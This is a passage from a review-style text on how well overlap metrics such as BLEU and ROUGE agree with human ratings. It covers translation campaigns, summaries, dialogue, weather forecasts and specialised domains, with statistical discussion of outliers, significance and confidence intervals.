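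Callison-Burch and colleagues found real evaluations in which BLEU disagreed with human raters. In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation run by the American standards institute NIST, the entry that human raters placed first came sixth on BLEU. The entry was unusual because English speakers who knew no Arabic had improved the output of a statistical system. With that entry included, BLEU explained 14% of the variation in adequacy ratings across the seven systems they plotted and almost none of the variation in fluency. They then compared two statistical systems with Systran, a program built on hand-written rules, and Systran's BLEU score was far lower than its human ratings warranted.

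In both cases BLEU undervalued a system that worked differently from competing systems. Statistical systems of the time learned their phrases from translated text and tended to reproduce the common ones, which suited BLEU because it counts matching phrases. Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that BLEU was suitable for tracking broad, incremental changes to one system and for comparing systems with similar designs, but not very different ones.

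### Reiter's review

Reiter set out to collect all such evidence using fixed criteria rather than selecting studies by reputation. He searched titles in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research, and kept studies that reported a correlation between standard BLEU and human evaluation over at least five systems or five texts. Five is the smallest number that can give a statistically significant Spearman correlation. The search yielded 284 correlations from 34 papers.

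Reiter compared BLEU to surrogate endpoints in medicine, such as viral load, and adapted the criteria a German institute uses to assess them. He classed correlations of 0.85 or more as high, those from 0.70 to 0.85 as medium, and lower ones as low, with a separate band for negative correlations. Only system-level correlations for machine translation were mostly medium or high. Segment-level correlations for translation were poor, as were correlations for other kinds of text generation.

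Even at the system level, the results varied a great deal. Ten WMT campaigns had reported how BLEU correlated with human rankings of systems that translated news between German and English:

| Campaign | Coefficient | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Spearman | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 2008 | Spearman | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 2009 | Spearman | 0.41 | −0.43 |
| 2010 | Spearman | 0.52 | 0.39 |
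| 2011 | Spearman | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 2012 | Spearman | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 2013 | Spearman | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 2014 | Pearson | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 2015 | Pearson | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 2016 | Pearson | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Only six of these twenty values reach Reiter's medium band. The languages, the kind of text and the type of human judgement were the same throughout, so he inferred that the correlation depends heavily on the particular systems, texts and rating procedure. A surrogate is useful only if it predicts the outcome in a new setting, and anyone who used the 2013 figure for English to German to predict the 2014 one would have been badly wrong.

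Nearly all the human evaluations Reiter reviewed were ratings or rankings by paid subjects, crowdworkers or the researchers themselves. Only one paper related system-level BLEU to how well people performed a task with the texts, and all of its correlations were low or negative. None of the evaluations measured the effect on real users. Reiter suggested that companies with online translation services could publish how BLEU relates to their own user trials.

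Reiter (2018) concludes that the evidence supports using BLEU for diagnosis during the development of translation systems, as its designers intended, but not for judging individual texts, evaluating other kinds of systems, or serving as a paper's main evidence that a new method works.

### How one bad system can produce a high correlation

Some of the high correlations also say less than they seem to. Take five systems of similar quality, with these scores:

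| System | Metric score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 72 |
| 2 | 31 | 70 |
| 3 | 32 | 73 |
| 4 | 33 | 70 |
| 5 | 34 | 72 |

If the Pearson correlation between metric scores and human ratings is exactly 0 for five good systems, adding a plainly broken sixth system with a metric score of 10 and a human rating of 40 can raise it to 0.98. The new point lies so far from the others that it supplies about 83% of the sum in the correlation's numerator, and a straight line through it and the cluster of the other five fits well. A paper could report 0.98 for this metric, but a developer who used it to choose among the five good systems would still do no better than chance.

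The broken sixth system inflates rank correlations less, because it counts only as the lowest rank however far behind it is. Including it still raises Spearman's $\rho$ from 0 to 0.44 and Kendall's $\tau$ from 0 to 0.33, since the metric correctly ranks it below every other system.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, showed that this happens in practice. To detect outliers they measured how far each system's human score lay from the median, in units of the typical distance from the median. Specifically, they computed

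$$z_i = \frac{y_i - \text{median}(y)}{1.483 \cdot \text{median}_j\,|y_j - \text{median}(y)|}$$

and removed systems with $|z_i|$ above 2.5. In the example the median rating is 71 and the median distance from it is 1, so the broken system has a $z$ of about −21 and no other system exceeds 1.4 in absolute value. When they applied the rule to the 2019 WMT campaign, the correlations of BLEU and other metrics fell for several language pairs. They advised researchers to stop using BLEU as the standard metric and not to rest important conclusions on small metric gains without human evaluation.

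The relevant correlation is the one among good systems, because developers usually compare a system with a slightly changed version of itself, and papers compare new systems with the best existing ones. Removing the outliers does discard some real information, since a metric should give a broken system a low score, but hardly anyone needs a metric to identify a broken system.

Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, replaced correlation with a measure closer to the decision developers face: how often a metric and human raters favour the same system in a pair. In the six-system example, the metric agrees with the raters on nine of the thirteen untied pairs, but on only four of eight once the broken system is removed. Their data came from Microsoft and covered 4,380 systems and 2.3 million human judgements of sentences, far more than any WMT campaign. BLEU agreed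 with the raters on about 75% of the pairs and the learned metric COMET on about 83%. Kocmi and colleagues argued that relying on BLEU alone had held back better models and led to bad deployment decisions.

BLEU agrees with human raters about which of two systems is better in 75% of comparisons. This is well above the 50% expected by chance and fits Reiter's view that the score is useful for diagnosis. In the other quarter, BLEU gives the higher score to the system that human raters judged worse, although some of those disagreements come from noise in the human ratings.

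### Better references and better raters

A low correlation with human ratings can result from problems with the reference translations or the raters, and Freitag and colleagues have studied both. To reduce translationese, the unnatural wording typical of translated text, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell asked linguists to paraphrase the standard references as freely as possible while keeping the meaning. BLEU scores against the paraphrases were much lower, but they correlated better with human ratings for the 2019 English-to-German systems. With the paraphrases, BLEU scores also reflected improvements that they had previously missed, such as those from back-translation, which trains a system on extra examples made by machine-translating target-language text into the source language. Scoring against several references at once did not improve the correlation for good systems. BLEU's poor record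 is therefore only partly due to its formula, which does better with references that do not favour one conventional wording.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), by Freitag, Foster and colleagues, examined the human raters. Professional translators re-evaluated top systems from WMT's 2020 campaign using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which the translator sees the whole document, marks each error and labels its type and severity. The usual scoring deducts one point for a minor error and five for a major one. The translators' ranking differed substantially from that of WMT's crowdworkers, and they clearly preferred the human translations to the machine ones, which the crowdworkers had not. Some automatic metrics that rely on pretrained language models agreed with the translators better than the crowdworkers did. By that standard, these metrics outperformed one of the instruments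 that researchers used to validate them, as the thermometer did in Cronbach and Meehl's example.

In the older studies, a correlation of 0.4 with crowd ratings may understate a metric's quality, and a correlation of 0.9 may show only that the metric's scores match the crowd's preferences. Which metric ranks highest also depends on how heavily the ratings weigh adequacy against fluency, which *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) treats as an adjustable setting.

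Ratings of single translations are noisy even when professionals give them. For *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), ten professional annotators scored 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the ten scores for a translation averaged 15.6 points. When the annotators compared two translations of the same text, they chose the better one 54.7% of the time on average, where "better" was defined by an expert-revised average of the annotators' scores. With ratings this noisy, no metric could correlate highly with any one annotator's scores at the segment level.

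### How large a BLEU difference has to be

Many researchers have treated a gain of about two BLEU points as one that people would notice. Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024), who organised that year's WMT metrics campaign, tested this rule in *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*. They ran a significance test on the experts' scores for each pair of systems, then fitted a curve that never falls to estimate how likely a significant difference in those scores was at each size of BLEU difference. The probability reached 80% at a difference of 5.4 BLEU points for English to German, 11 for English to Spanish and 1.4 for Japanese to Chinese.

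The figure of 11 is uncertain. When the organisers left out one system at a time and predicted its comparisons from the rest, the precision for English to Spanish ranged from 0 to 100%. For the 2025 campaign, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues pooled 14 language pairs, also took the direction of the difference into account, and put the threshold at 3.0 points (*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, 2025). Its precision stayed between 86% and 92% across repeated tests.

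They also calculated how large a BLEU difference must be to be statistically significant, meaning that it would probably hold up on a different selection of test sentences. The threshold was only 0.87 points. A paper can therefore correctly report a significant gain of 1.5 points without good reason to expect that human raters would see an improvement. Post found an average gap of 1.0 points between tokenisation schemes, which also exceeds 0.87, so a change of scoring script alone can produce a "significant" gain.

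Lavie and colleagues warn that their thresholds should not replace significance tests or human evaluation. A single number for 14 language pairs also hides differences between languages as large as those seen in 2024.

### The case for keeping BLEU

BLEU has advantages for the purpose its designers intended. It runs in seconds on an ordinary computer, and anyone can trace a score back to the n-grams that produced it. With fixed software and references it gives the same score every time, whereas a software update changed COMET's scores for identical translations. Because BLEU isn't trained on human ratings, it cannot overfit to them. The 2024 organisers cite work on biomedical translations in which trained metrics appeared to have overfitted to the subjects of earlier WMT campaigns.

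BLEU is most useful when a developer compares versions of one system. The versions usually share a vocabulary, a style and a tendency towards literal or free translation, so most of BLEU's systematic errors affect both equally and cancel out when the scores are compared. If a change such as back-translation alters the style, the errors no longer cancel. The problem is worse when comparing a phrase-based system with a large language model, since the two may word correct translations quite differently.

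Learned metrics such as COMET weaken part of this defence. COMET is free to download and quick enough for daily use, so BLEU's advantage in price and speed is smaller than it was in 2002. Larger learned metrics take more computing power to run. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, describe a metric built on a language model with 12 billion parameters and trained on ratings from nine years of WMT campaigns and on artificial examples of bad translations. They still regard human evaluation as the most reliable method and justify automatic metrics on the grounds that human evaluation is expensive and slow.

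Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, propose a way to use a flawed metric without trusting it. Suppose people have rated two systems' translations of a few hundred segments, and a metric has scored thousands more. Let $\bar{h}$ be the average difference between the two systems in human ratings on the rated segments, and let $\bar{m}_{\text{rated}}$ and $\bar{m}_{\text{rest}}$ be the average differences in metric scores on the rated segments and on the rest. Their estimate of the true difference in human ratings is

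$$\hat{\delta} = \bar{h} + \lambda\,(\bar{m}_{\text{rest}} - \bar{m}_{\text{rated}})$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight the metric gets. If the metric unfairly favours one system by two points, it does so on both sets of segments and the bias cancels. What remains is a correction for the chance that the rated segments happened to suit one of the systems. With the best choice of $\lambda$ and many more unrated than rated segments, the share of human ratings saved is about the square of the correlation between the human and metric differences on single segments. A correlation of 0.3 saves 9% of the ratings and a correlation of 0.6 saves 36%. A metric can thus be worth running even if its correlation is too low for it to decide anything on its own.

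### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The 2025 results differed from those of earlier campaigns, which by 2024 seemed to have settled the question against BLEU. The title of the 2022 campaign report included the advice "Stop using BLEU", and learned metrics again outperformed overlap metrics in 2024.

Lavie and colleagues tested the scorers on 16 language pairs, 14 of which had reference translations. At the system level they used soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which compares how confident the raters and the metric are that one system beats another. For each pair of systems, a significance test gives a p-value $p^h$ from the human ratings and $p^m$ from the metric scores, and

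$$\text{SPA} = \text{average over pairs of } \left(1 - |p^h - p^m|\right)$$

At the segment level, the organisers took pairs of translations of the same source text and counted how often the metric and the rater agreed on which translation was better or that the two were tied. The 2026 campaign kept SPA but changed the segment-level measure to a Pearson correlation between differences in scores (PDP). The 2026 figures below come from the organisers' findings, as reprinted by the Tencent Hunyuan Team.

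| Scorer | Type | 2025, systems (SPA) | 2025, segments (accuracy) | 2026, systems (SPA) | 2026, segments (PDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | overlap | 0.770 | 0.543 | – | – |
| spBLEU (BLEU on word pieces) | overlap | 0.784 | 0.551 | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| chrF (runs of characters) | overlap | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| BERTScore | embedding | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET-22 | learned | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
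| MetricX-25 | learned | 0.711 | 0.530 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | model judge | 0.849 | 0.489 | – | – |
| Claude 4 | model judge | 0.833 | 0.352 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | model judge | – | – | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | model judge | – | – | 0.920 | 0.735 |

In 2025 the best model judges ranked systems better than BLEU did, but BLEU beat the two learned metrics on both whole systems and single segments. It also beat GPT-4.1 on single segments. However, its segment score of 0.543 was only about five percentage points above the 0.494 of a deliberately handicapped model that the organisers had included, which was given the translation but not the source or the reference.

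Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain the reversal. The source texts were harder and longer than in earlier years, and the languages more varied. To check whether SPA was responsible, they instead counted how often the metrics and human judges agreed on which system was better, and the results barely changed. Some developers had tuned their translation systems to learned metrics, which explains part of the reversal. Without the systems likely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22 rose to 0.770, level with BLEU at 0.769. The competition's organisers had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that automatic scores may favour systems that re-rank their own candidate translations.

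The 2025 data also show how much BLEU depends on the reference. Human raters placed the reference translation above every system in some language pairs and in the middle of the field in others. BLEU's system-level score was 0.151 lower in the second group, while the score for GPT-4.1, which did not use the reference, was 0.030 lower.

Overlap metrics also missed some of the worst failures. Several systems that should have produced Serbian in Cyrillic script wrote it in Latin script, and raters gave such output very low scores. The organisers tested how well each scorer identified translations rated below 10 out of 100, using each one's most favourable cut-off. For English to Serbian, a second human rater achieved an F1 of 86%, GPT-4.1 74% and BLEU 18%.

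For its 2026 references, WMT used machine translations that people had corrected, or ones that a program had generated and selected, instead of commissioning translations from scratch (WMT, 2026). An overlap metric therefore partly measures closeness to the machine translation behind the reference, which could help or hurt the metric depending on which systems produce similar wording. Raters also saw three systems' translations of a passage side by side. The reprinted results cover the eight language pairs that WMT asked participants to prioritise, including English to Icelandic and English to Northern Sámi.

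Model judges now led on both measures, with a wide margin on segments. Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 0.736 without using a reference, against 0.566 for spBLEU. The old overlap metrics still ranked whole systems slightly better than COMET-22 did. The languages, references and segment-level measure all changed between the two years, so the rise in the figures does not show how much the scorers improved.

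### Studies with few systems and few raters

Researchers who work on languages or genres outside the campaigns often run their own small correlation studies, which need careful interpretation. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) compares three systems per language, and a metric that ranks three systems at random matches the human ranking exactly one time in six. The study reports a Spearman correlation of 1.0 between BLEU and human ratings for Fongbe, a language of Benin, but its own figures give 0.5. The raters put Gemini first, GPT-4o second and Claude third, while BLEU reversed the last two. The raters separated those two systems by only 0.02 points, so the disagreement means little.

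Literary translation is a harder test, because a good translator can render an allusion in many ways. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) compared BLEU and human rankings of eight models on the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* and found almost no agreement ($\tau$ below 0.1). The newer metrics agreed somewhat better with the human rankings, but on single passages every metric correlated very weakly with the human scores.

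De Gibert and de Gibert (2026), in *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto*, compared three systems on 100 sentences in each direction between Spanish and Esperanto, with one annotator per direction. For translation into Esperanto, BLEU agreed with the annotator on the better of two translations 52.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance over roughly 290 comparisons. For translation into Spanish, it agreed 66.8% of the time. The learned metric MetricX reached 66.3% into Esperanto and 70.8% into Spanish, although its developers had not trained it on ratings of Esperanto. De Gibert and de Gibert did the annotation themselves, and a second annotator for each direction might have changed the figures.

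The metrics and the annotators agreed on which system was best. NLLB, a multilingual translation model, had the highest scores, and the annotators chose its translation as the best about half the time in both directions. De Gibert and de Gibert chose chrF++, a relative of chrF, as their main metric because of the 2025 WMT results. On their own sentences, it scored the better translation higher 55.8% of the time into Esperanto and 67.2% into Spanish, less often than either learned metric in each direction.

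## Correlation with human judgement in summaries, dialogue and other tasks

In translation, the source text determines what the output has to say, so two good translations of a sentence usually share some words. A summariser, however, has to choose what to report, and a chatbot can sensibly answer a suggestion with yes or no. Overlap with one reference should therefore be a weaker sign of quality in these tasks, and Reiter's 2018 review did find lower correlations outside translation. The best-known studies tested programs that predate large language models, so their figures do not show how BLEU or ROUGE behaves on current systems.

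### Weather forecasts

Reiter and Belz (2009), in *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics*, studied methods for turning numerical predictions into short wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs. In the second of their two experiments, 14 experienced forecast readers rated texts shown next to the raw numbers on two seven-point scales, one for clarity and readability and the other for accuracy and appropriateness. The texts covered 14 dates and came from six generation methods and the original forecasters. Three other meteorologists wrote the reference texts from the same numbers.

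| Source of the text | Who chose the content | Clarity | Accuracy | BLEU | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SumTime | program | 5.04 | 5.07 | 0.187 | 0.155 |
| pCRU-greedy | forecaster | 4.79 | 4.32 | 0.244 | 0.180 |
| SumTime-Hybrid | forecaster | 4.61 | 3.96 | 0.281 | 0.227 |
| pCRU-roulette | forecaster | 4.54 | 3.89 | 0.221 | 0.169 |
| Original forecasts | forecaster | 4.50 | 4.11 | 0.227 | 0.210 |
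| Template | program | 4.04 | 4.46 | 0.106 | 0.089 |
| pCRU-random | forecaster | 3.64 | 3.79 | 0.162 | 0.156 |

SumTime follows hand-written rules, and Template fills in set phrases according to a forecaster's flowchart. The three pCRU methods and SumTime-Hybrid only put into words content that a human forecaster had already selected. Readers rated SumTime highest for both qualities, above the human forecasters, but it ranked fifth of seven on BLEU. Template ranked second for accuracy and last on BLEU.

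Across the seven sources, BLEU's Pearson correlation with clarity was 0.58 and ROUGE-2's was 0.40. The only significant correlation with clarity was 0.70, for NIST, a variant of BLEU that gives rarer n-grams more weight. All five metrics in the study correlated negatively with accuracy, with coefficients from −0.12 to −0.38.

Seven points leave a great deal of uncertainty. For a Pearson correlation $r$ over $n$ points, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values compatible with the data) is approximately

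$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh} r \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

For BLEU and accuracy ($r=-0.28$, $n=7$), the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.85 to 0.60. BLEU is therefore very unlikely to have followed accuracy closely among these systems, but the true correlation could be moderately positive, zero or negative. The interval for BLEU and clarity is also wide, from −0.31 to 0.93. Reiter and Belz note that none of their correlations would remain significant after a strict correction for testing several metrics.

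The table suggests why the metrics tracked accuracy less well than clarity. The two methods that chose their own content received the highest accuracy ratings, but both scored badly on BLEU. Human forecasters wrote the references, so texts whose content another forecaster had selected probably had an advantage on BLEU. When Reiter and Belz kept only the five sources with the same content, BLEU's correlation with clarity rose to 0.86. They concluded that such metrics could, with caution, supplement human judgement of language quality, but that nobody should use them to evaluate content.

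This is a problem because readers care more about content than readability. In an earlier evaluation of SumTime, forecast readers compared pairs of texts. When they found one text easier to read and the other more accurate, they judged the more accurate one more appropriate overall in 55% of cases and the more readable one in 18%.

### Dialogue

A conversational reply is much less constrained than a forecast. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person who suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply declines and asks for something active, while another reply accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. Both are reasonable, but they share no words, so the accepting reply gets a BLEU score of 0.

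Liu and colleagues took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a forum for help with the Ubuntu operating system. For each conversation they collected five replies: one drawn at random from elsewhere in the data, three chosen or generated by programs, and one written by a person. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then compared each reply's metric scores with its ratings, using 100 replies from each source.

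On the Twitter replies, the Spearman correlation with human judgement was 0.36 for BLEU-2 (BLEU with runs of up to two words), 0.34 for BLEU-4, 0.19 for METEOR and 0.12 for ROUGE-L. Three embedding metrics reached 0.21 to 0.23. On the Ubuntu replies, the correlations were all between −0.14 and 0.12, and none was significant.

Liu and colleagues split the raters into two random halves, and the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.95, so unreliable ratings can't explain correlations this low. The replies also ranged from random to human-written, a wide spread of quality that usually raises a correlation.

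The highest correlation, for BLEU-2 on Twitter, fell from 0.36 to 0.20 when the researchers removed function words and punctuation. Only four replies had a BLEU-4 score above one in a billion, so BLEU-4 was hardly measuring four-word matches. Its correlation came from smoothing, which lets matches of single words and bigrams contribute slightly to the score. Replies that differed in length from the reference by more than about six words got little more than half the average BLEU-2 score of the others, although the raters liked the two groups almost equally.

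The Ubuntu data also show how a significant difference in scores can mislead. One embedding metric, which averages the word vectors of each reply and compares the averages, had no significant correlation with people's judgements of the replies in this forum. Yet it gave 0.58 to a more elaborate neural network and 0.13 to a simpler one, with margins of error of 0.003. A researcher who saw only those scores would have reported a large, reliable improvement.

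These results apply to short replies scored against a single reference. Liu and colleagues expected overlap metrics to do better where a program only has to put into words a decision already made, such as which restaurant to offer, because there are fewer good answers.

### Sentences from data

Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017), in *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, tested 21 metrics on systems that turn a list of facts about a hotel or restaurant, such as its type and price range, into a sentence. They collected 2,460 outputs from three systems on three datasets. Three crowdworkers scored each output from 1 to 6 for informativeness (whether it gave all the useful facts), naturalness (whether a native speaker could have produced it) and quality (grammar and fluency). The researchers then correlated each metric's scores with these ratings, one sentence at a time.

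The highest correlation was 0.33, between human ratings of informativeness and the number of words per sentence, for one system on one dataset. On the same outputs, the best overlap metric, single-word BLEU, reached 0.30. On other outputs, the best word-based metric's correlation with informativeness ranged from 0.09 to 0.28, and the correlations with naturalness and quality never exceeded 0.20 in absolute value.

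Novikova and colleagues also ran a simpler test, checking whether a metric ranked two sentences expressing the same facts as the raters had, including ties. The metrics were right in 31% to 50% of cases, compared with 25% to 45% for random scores.

Part of the reason is that most of the sentences were good. Raters gave at least 5 out of 6 for informativeness to 79% of the outputs, and poor ratings made up no more than 7%. The word-based metrics correlated with the ratings at 0.3 to 0.5 among outputs rated poor for informativeness, but at no more than about 0.2 among average and good outputs. A metric may therefore help a developer find the few failures but be nearly useless for choosing between two acceptable sentences.

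Word overlap seemed to agree better with human ratings when scores were averaged over whole systems. Each of the three datasets allowed one comparison between two systems. The system with more word overlap had the higher informativeness rating in all three comparisons, the higher naturalness rating in two, and the higher quality rating in one. Three comparisons are weak evidence, since chance alone would produce agreement in all three one time in eight, but the order fits the segment-level results, in which overlap corresponded more closely to informativeness than to grammar or fluency.

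In the weather study, overlap correlated with language quality but not with content, the reverse of the restaurant result. This is probably because the tasks differed. The restaurant systems had to mention every fact on a list, so a missing fact usually meant missing words. SumTime had to decide which changes in the wind were worth mentioning, and readers could still be happy with its choices when they differed from those of the reference writers.

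An earlier study of paraphrasing by Stent, Marge and Singhai (2005), which Reiter and Belz discuss, also found that metrics correlated with adequacy but not with fluency. The only reference was the sentence to be paraphrased. A program that changed little would score high and was unlikely to distort the meaning, so the metrics may mainly have measured how little the program changed the sentence.

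### Summaries

Lin validated ROUGE against human ratings from 2001 to 2003. He reported that using several references gave higher correlations than using one, although one was enough for ROUGE to be useful. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) describes later researchers' findings from such data. Rankel and colleagues (2013) found that some less commonly reported versions of ROUGE agreed better with human judgement than the usual ones.

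Peyrard (2019) pointed out that the human ratings researchers used to validate metrics came mostly from American evaluation campaigns of the 2000s, whose summaries were worse than those of later systems. The metrics agreed with each other on summaries in that quality range but disagreed widely on summaries in the higher range typical of newer systems. When two metrics rank the same summaries in opposite orders, at most one can be right, and researchers could not tell which from the old ratings.

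Fabbri and colleagues collected new ratings for neural summarisers published between 2017 and 2019. They took 100 news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset and 17 sets of summaries (from 16 models, one in two versions). Three people with experience of summarisation research and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 for four qualities:

- coherence, meaning that the sentences form a connected text
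- consistency, meaning that the summary says nothing the article does not support, which is also known as source faithfulness
- fluency, meaning that the individual sentences are well formed
- relevance, meaning that the summary selects the important content

The crowdworkers' average ratings had almost no correlation with the experts', so Fabbri and colleagues used only the experts' ratings to test the metrics. The experts also disagreed a good deal at first, but their agreement, measured by a standard coefficient, rose from 0.41 to 0.71 after a second round in which they re-examined cases where one expert's rating was far from the others'. Xiao and colleagues later reanalysed these ratings to see whether metrics and raters distinguish between the four qualities.

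The correlations below are system-level Kendall's $\tau$. The metrics had eleven references for each article, the original and ten written by other people, so conditions were much better than in most published evaluations.

| Score | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-3 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
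| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| METEOR | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| chrF | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| BERTScore, recall | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| BERTScore, precision | 0.06 | −0.19 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore, F1 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Length of the summary | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Average length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

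Many of these values could be chance. If a metric had no relation to the ratings, its $\tau$ over $N$ systems would still vary around zero with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2N+5)}{9N(N-1)}}$$

In a study of 17 systems, Kendall's tau between human ratings and an unrelated metric has a standard deviation of 0.18, so it would fall between −0.35 and 0.35 in 95% of such studies. Of the 24 automatic metrics that Fabbri and colleagues tested, only chrF falls outside this range for coherence. ROUGE-L and BLEU fall within it for all four qualities rated: coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Differences between metrics as small as 0.53 against 0.59 are too small to be meaningful with 17 systems.

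The correlations with consistency are the highest in the table, but they may not show that ROUGE measures faithfulness. Fabbri and colleagues did not expect this result and attribute it to the models, most of which copied long passages from the article. A copied sentence can hardly contradict its source. The last row of the table gives a measure of copying that uses no reference summary, the share of three-word sequences that do not occur in the article. It correlates with consistency at −0.57, almost as strongly as ROUGE-3 does. ROUGE-3 may therefore follow consistency only because both rise when a system copies. A current language model that rewords the article throughout could be perfectly faithful and get a low ROUGE-3 score.

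BERTScore's correlation with consistency depends heavily on whether recall, precision or F1 is reported, a choice that papers seldom discuss. Recall correlates at 0.66, precision at −0.19 and the usual F1 at 0.04. Length is a likely reason. A longer summary has more chances to cover the references, which raises recall, and more words that match nothing, which lowers precision. The longer summaries in this collection also tended to be more consistent, with a correlation of 0.43 between length and consistency.

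ROUGE scores and expert ratings gave opposite rankings for two systems in the collection. Lead-3 copies the first three sentences of the article, while Bottom-Up is a neural model that selects passages and then rewrites them. Bottom-Up scored higher on all seven versions of ROUGE, with 41.2 against 39.9 on ROUGE-1 and 38.2 against 36.1 on ROUGE-L. The experts rated Lead-3 higher on all four qualities, with 4.16 against 2.73 for coherence and 4.14 against 3.38 for relevance.

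The references were part of the problem. The experts rated them at 4.47 for consistency, below 14 of the 17 sets of machine summaries, and 3.26 for coherence, below 12 of them. CNN and the *Daily Mail* had published these texts as bullet points, which the makers of the dataset joined together. Some contain facts that are not in the article or invitations to click for more news. Making these systems' summaries more like the references could therefore make them worse in the experts' judgement.

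### Contracts, sewing patterns and law exams

Recent studies of specialised texts, all using large language models, give correlations from negative to about 0.7. The correlations differ in large part because the raters were marking different things.

Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, evaluated answers to questions about contracts, using about a thousand questions with answers from a company collection and 170 from LegalBench, an open collection of legal tasks. Legal experts scored each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness and for relevance, which included whether it omitted anything critical. Seven versions of BLEU and ROUGE correlated with correctness at 0.09 to 0.20 and with relevance at 0.05 to 0.25. BERTScore did no better, at 0.06 to 0.17.

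Enguehard and colleagues were promoting their own method, a model judge that splits an answer into separate assertions and checks each one. Its correlations with human ratings of correctness were 0.26 and 0.70 on the two collections. The researchers warn that more than 90% of the answers were fully correct, so the correlations for correctness depend on a few bad answers, and changing a single score can move them a lot. But the LegalBench set included 20 answers that they had deliberately made wrong or partly wrong, which any metric sensitive to errors should have detected easily. Their own method benefited from these answers, while BLEU and ROUGE, which can score a wrong answer highly if it uses most of the right words, stayed at or below 0.20.

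In *Evaluating Spatiotemporal Consistency in Automatically Generated Sewing Instructions*, Geiger, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write instructions for 22 garments with several prompting methods, and wrote a reference for each garment themselves. Twenty people with sewing experience rated a subset of the instructions. They judged each step on criteria such as whether it was clear enough to follow, and the whole on whether a reader could assemble the garment. BLEU correlated negatively with all seven ratings, from −0.07 to −0.29. The correlations for ROUGE-L and BERTScore were between −0.20 and 0.03.

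With so few texts, these figures are better evidence of no useful relation than of a reversed one. A weak relation is likely in this task because a garment can be assembled in many valid orders and a single reference describes only one. Geiger and colleagues found 1,709 valid orders per garment on average, and more than 5,000 for a shirt. They propose a metric that compares the order of assembly with all the valid ones. Its correlation with the sewers' judgements was only a little better, at 0.05 to 0.23. Its correlation with the number of errors that the researchers had counted in the instructions was −0.60, compared with −0.11 for BLEU. A good metric should have a negative correlation here, since its score should fall as errors increase.

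Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, report the opposite result for German law exams, in which candidates write a full legal opinion on a case. They selected 45 solutions, three for each of 15 cases, with one by a person working alone, one by a person using AI and one by a language model. Three reviewers who did not know the origin of the solutions graded each one out of 100. The average grades correlated at 0.70 with BLEU, 0.68 with ROUGE and 0.72 with METEOR. The formula given for the weather forecasts puts the interval for BLEU at 0.51 to 0.82, though the true interval is probably somewhat wider because the solutions are grouped by case. Even the lower end is far above any correlation that BLEU, ROUGE or BERTScore reached in the contract study.

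| Study | What the raters judged | BLEU | ROUGE | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enguehard and colleagues, company contracts | correctness of an answer | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Enguehard and colleagues, LegalBench | correctness of an answer | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Geiger and colleagues | whether a reader could assemble the garment | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.14 |
| Nagl and colleagues | exam grade | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

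(The figures for the contract study are for BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L, and the last BERTScore covers only the 15 solutions that language models wrote.)

The difference arises mainly because the exam graders and the metrics both relied on an expert's model solution. The graders used a rubric that refers to it, and the metrics compared each text with it. Nagl and colleagues acknowledge that some correlation is therefore to be expected from any competent grader. Relying on the model solution is legitimate for an exam, where the grade partly means closeness to that solution, but the correlation doesn't show that BLEU would recognise a sound legal argument missing from it.

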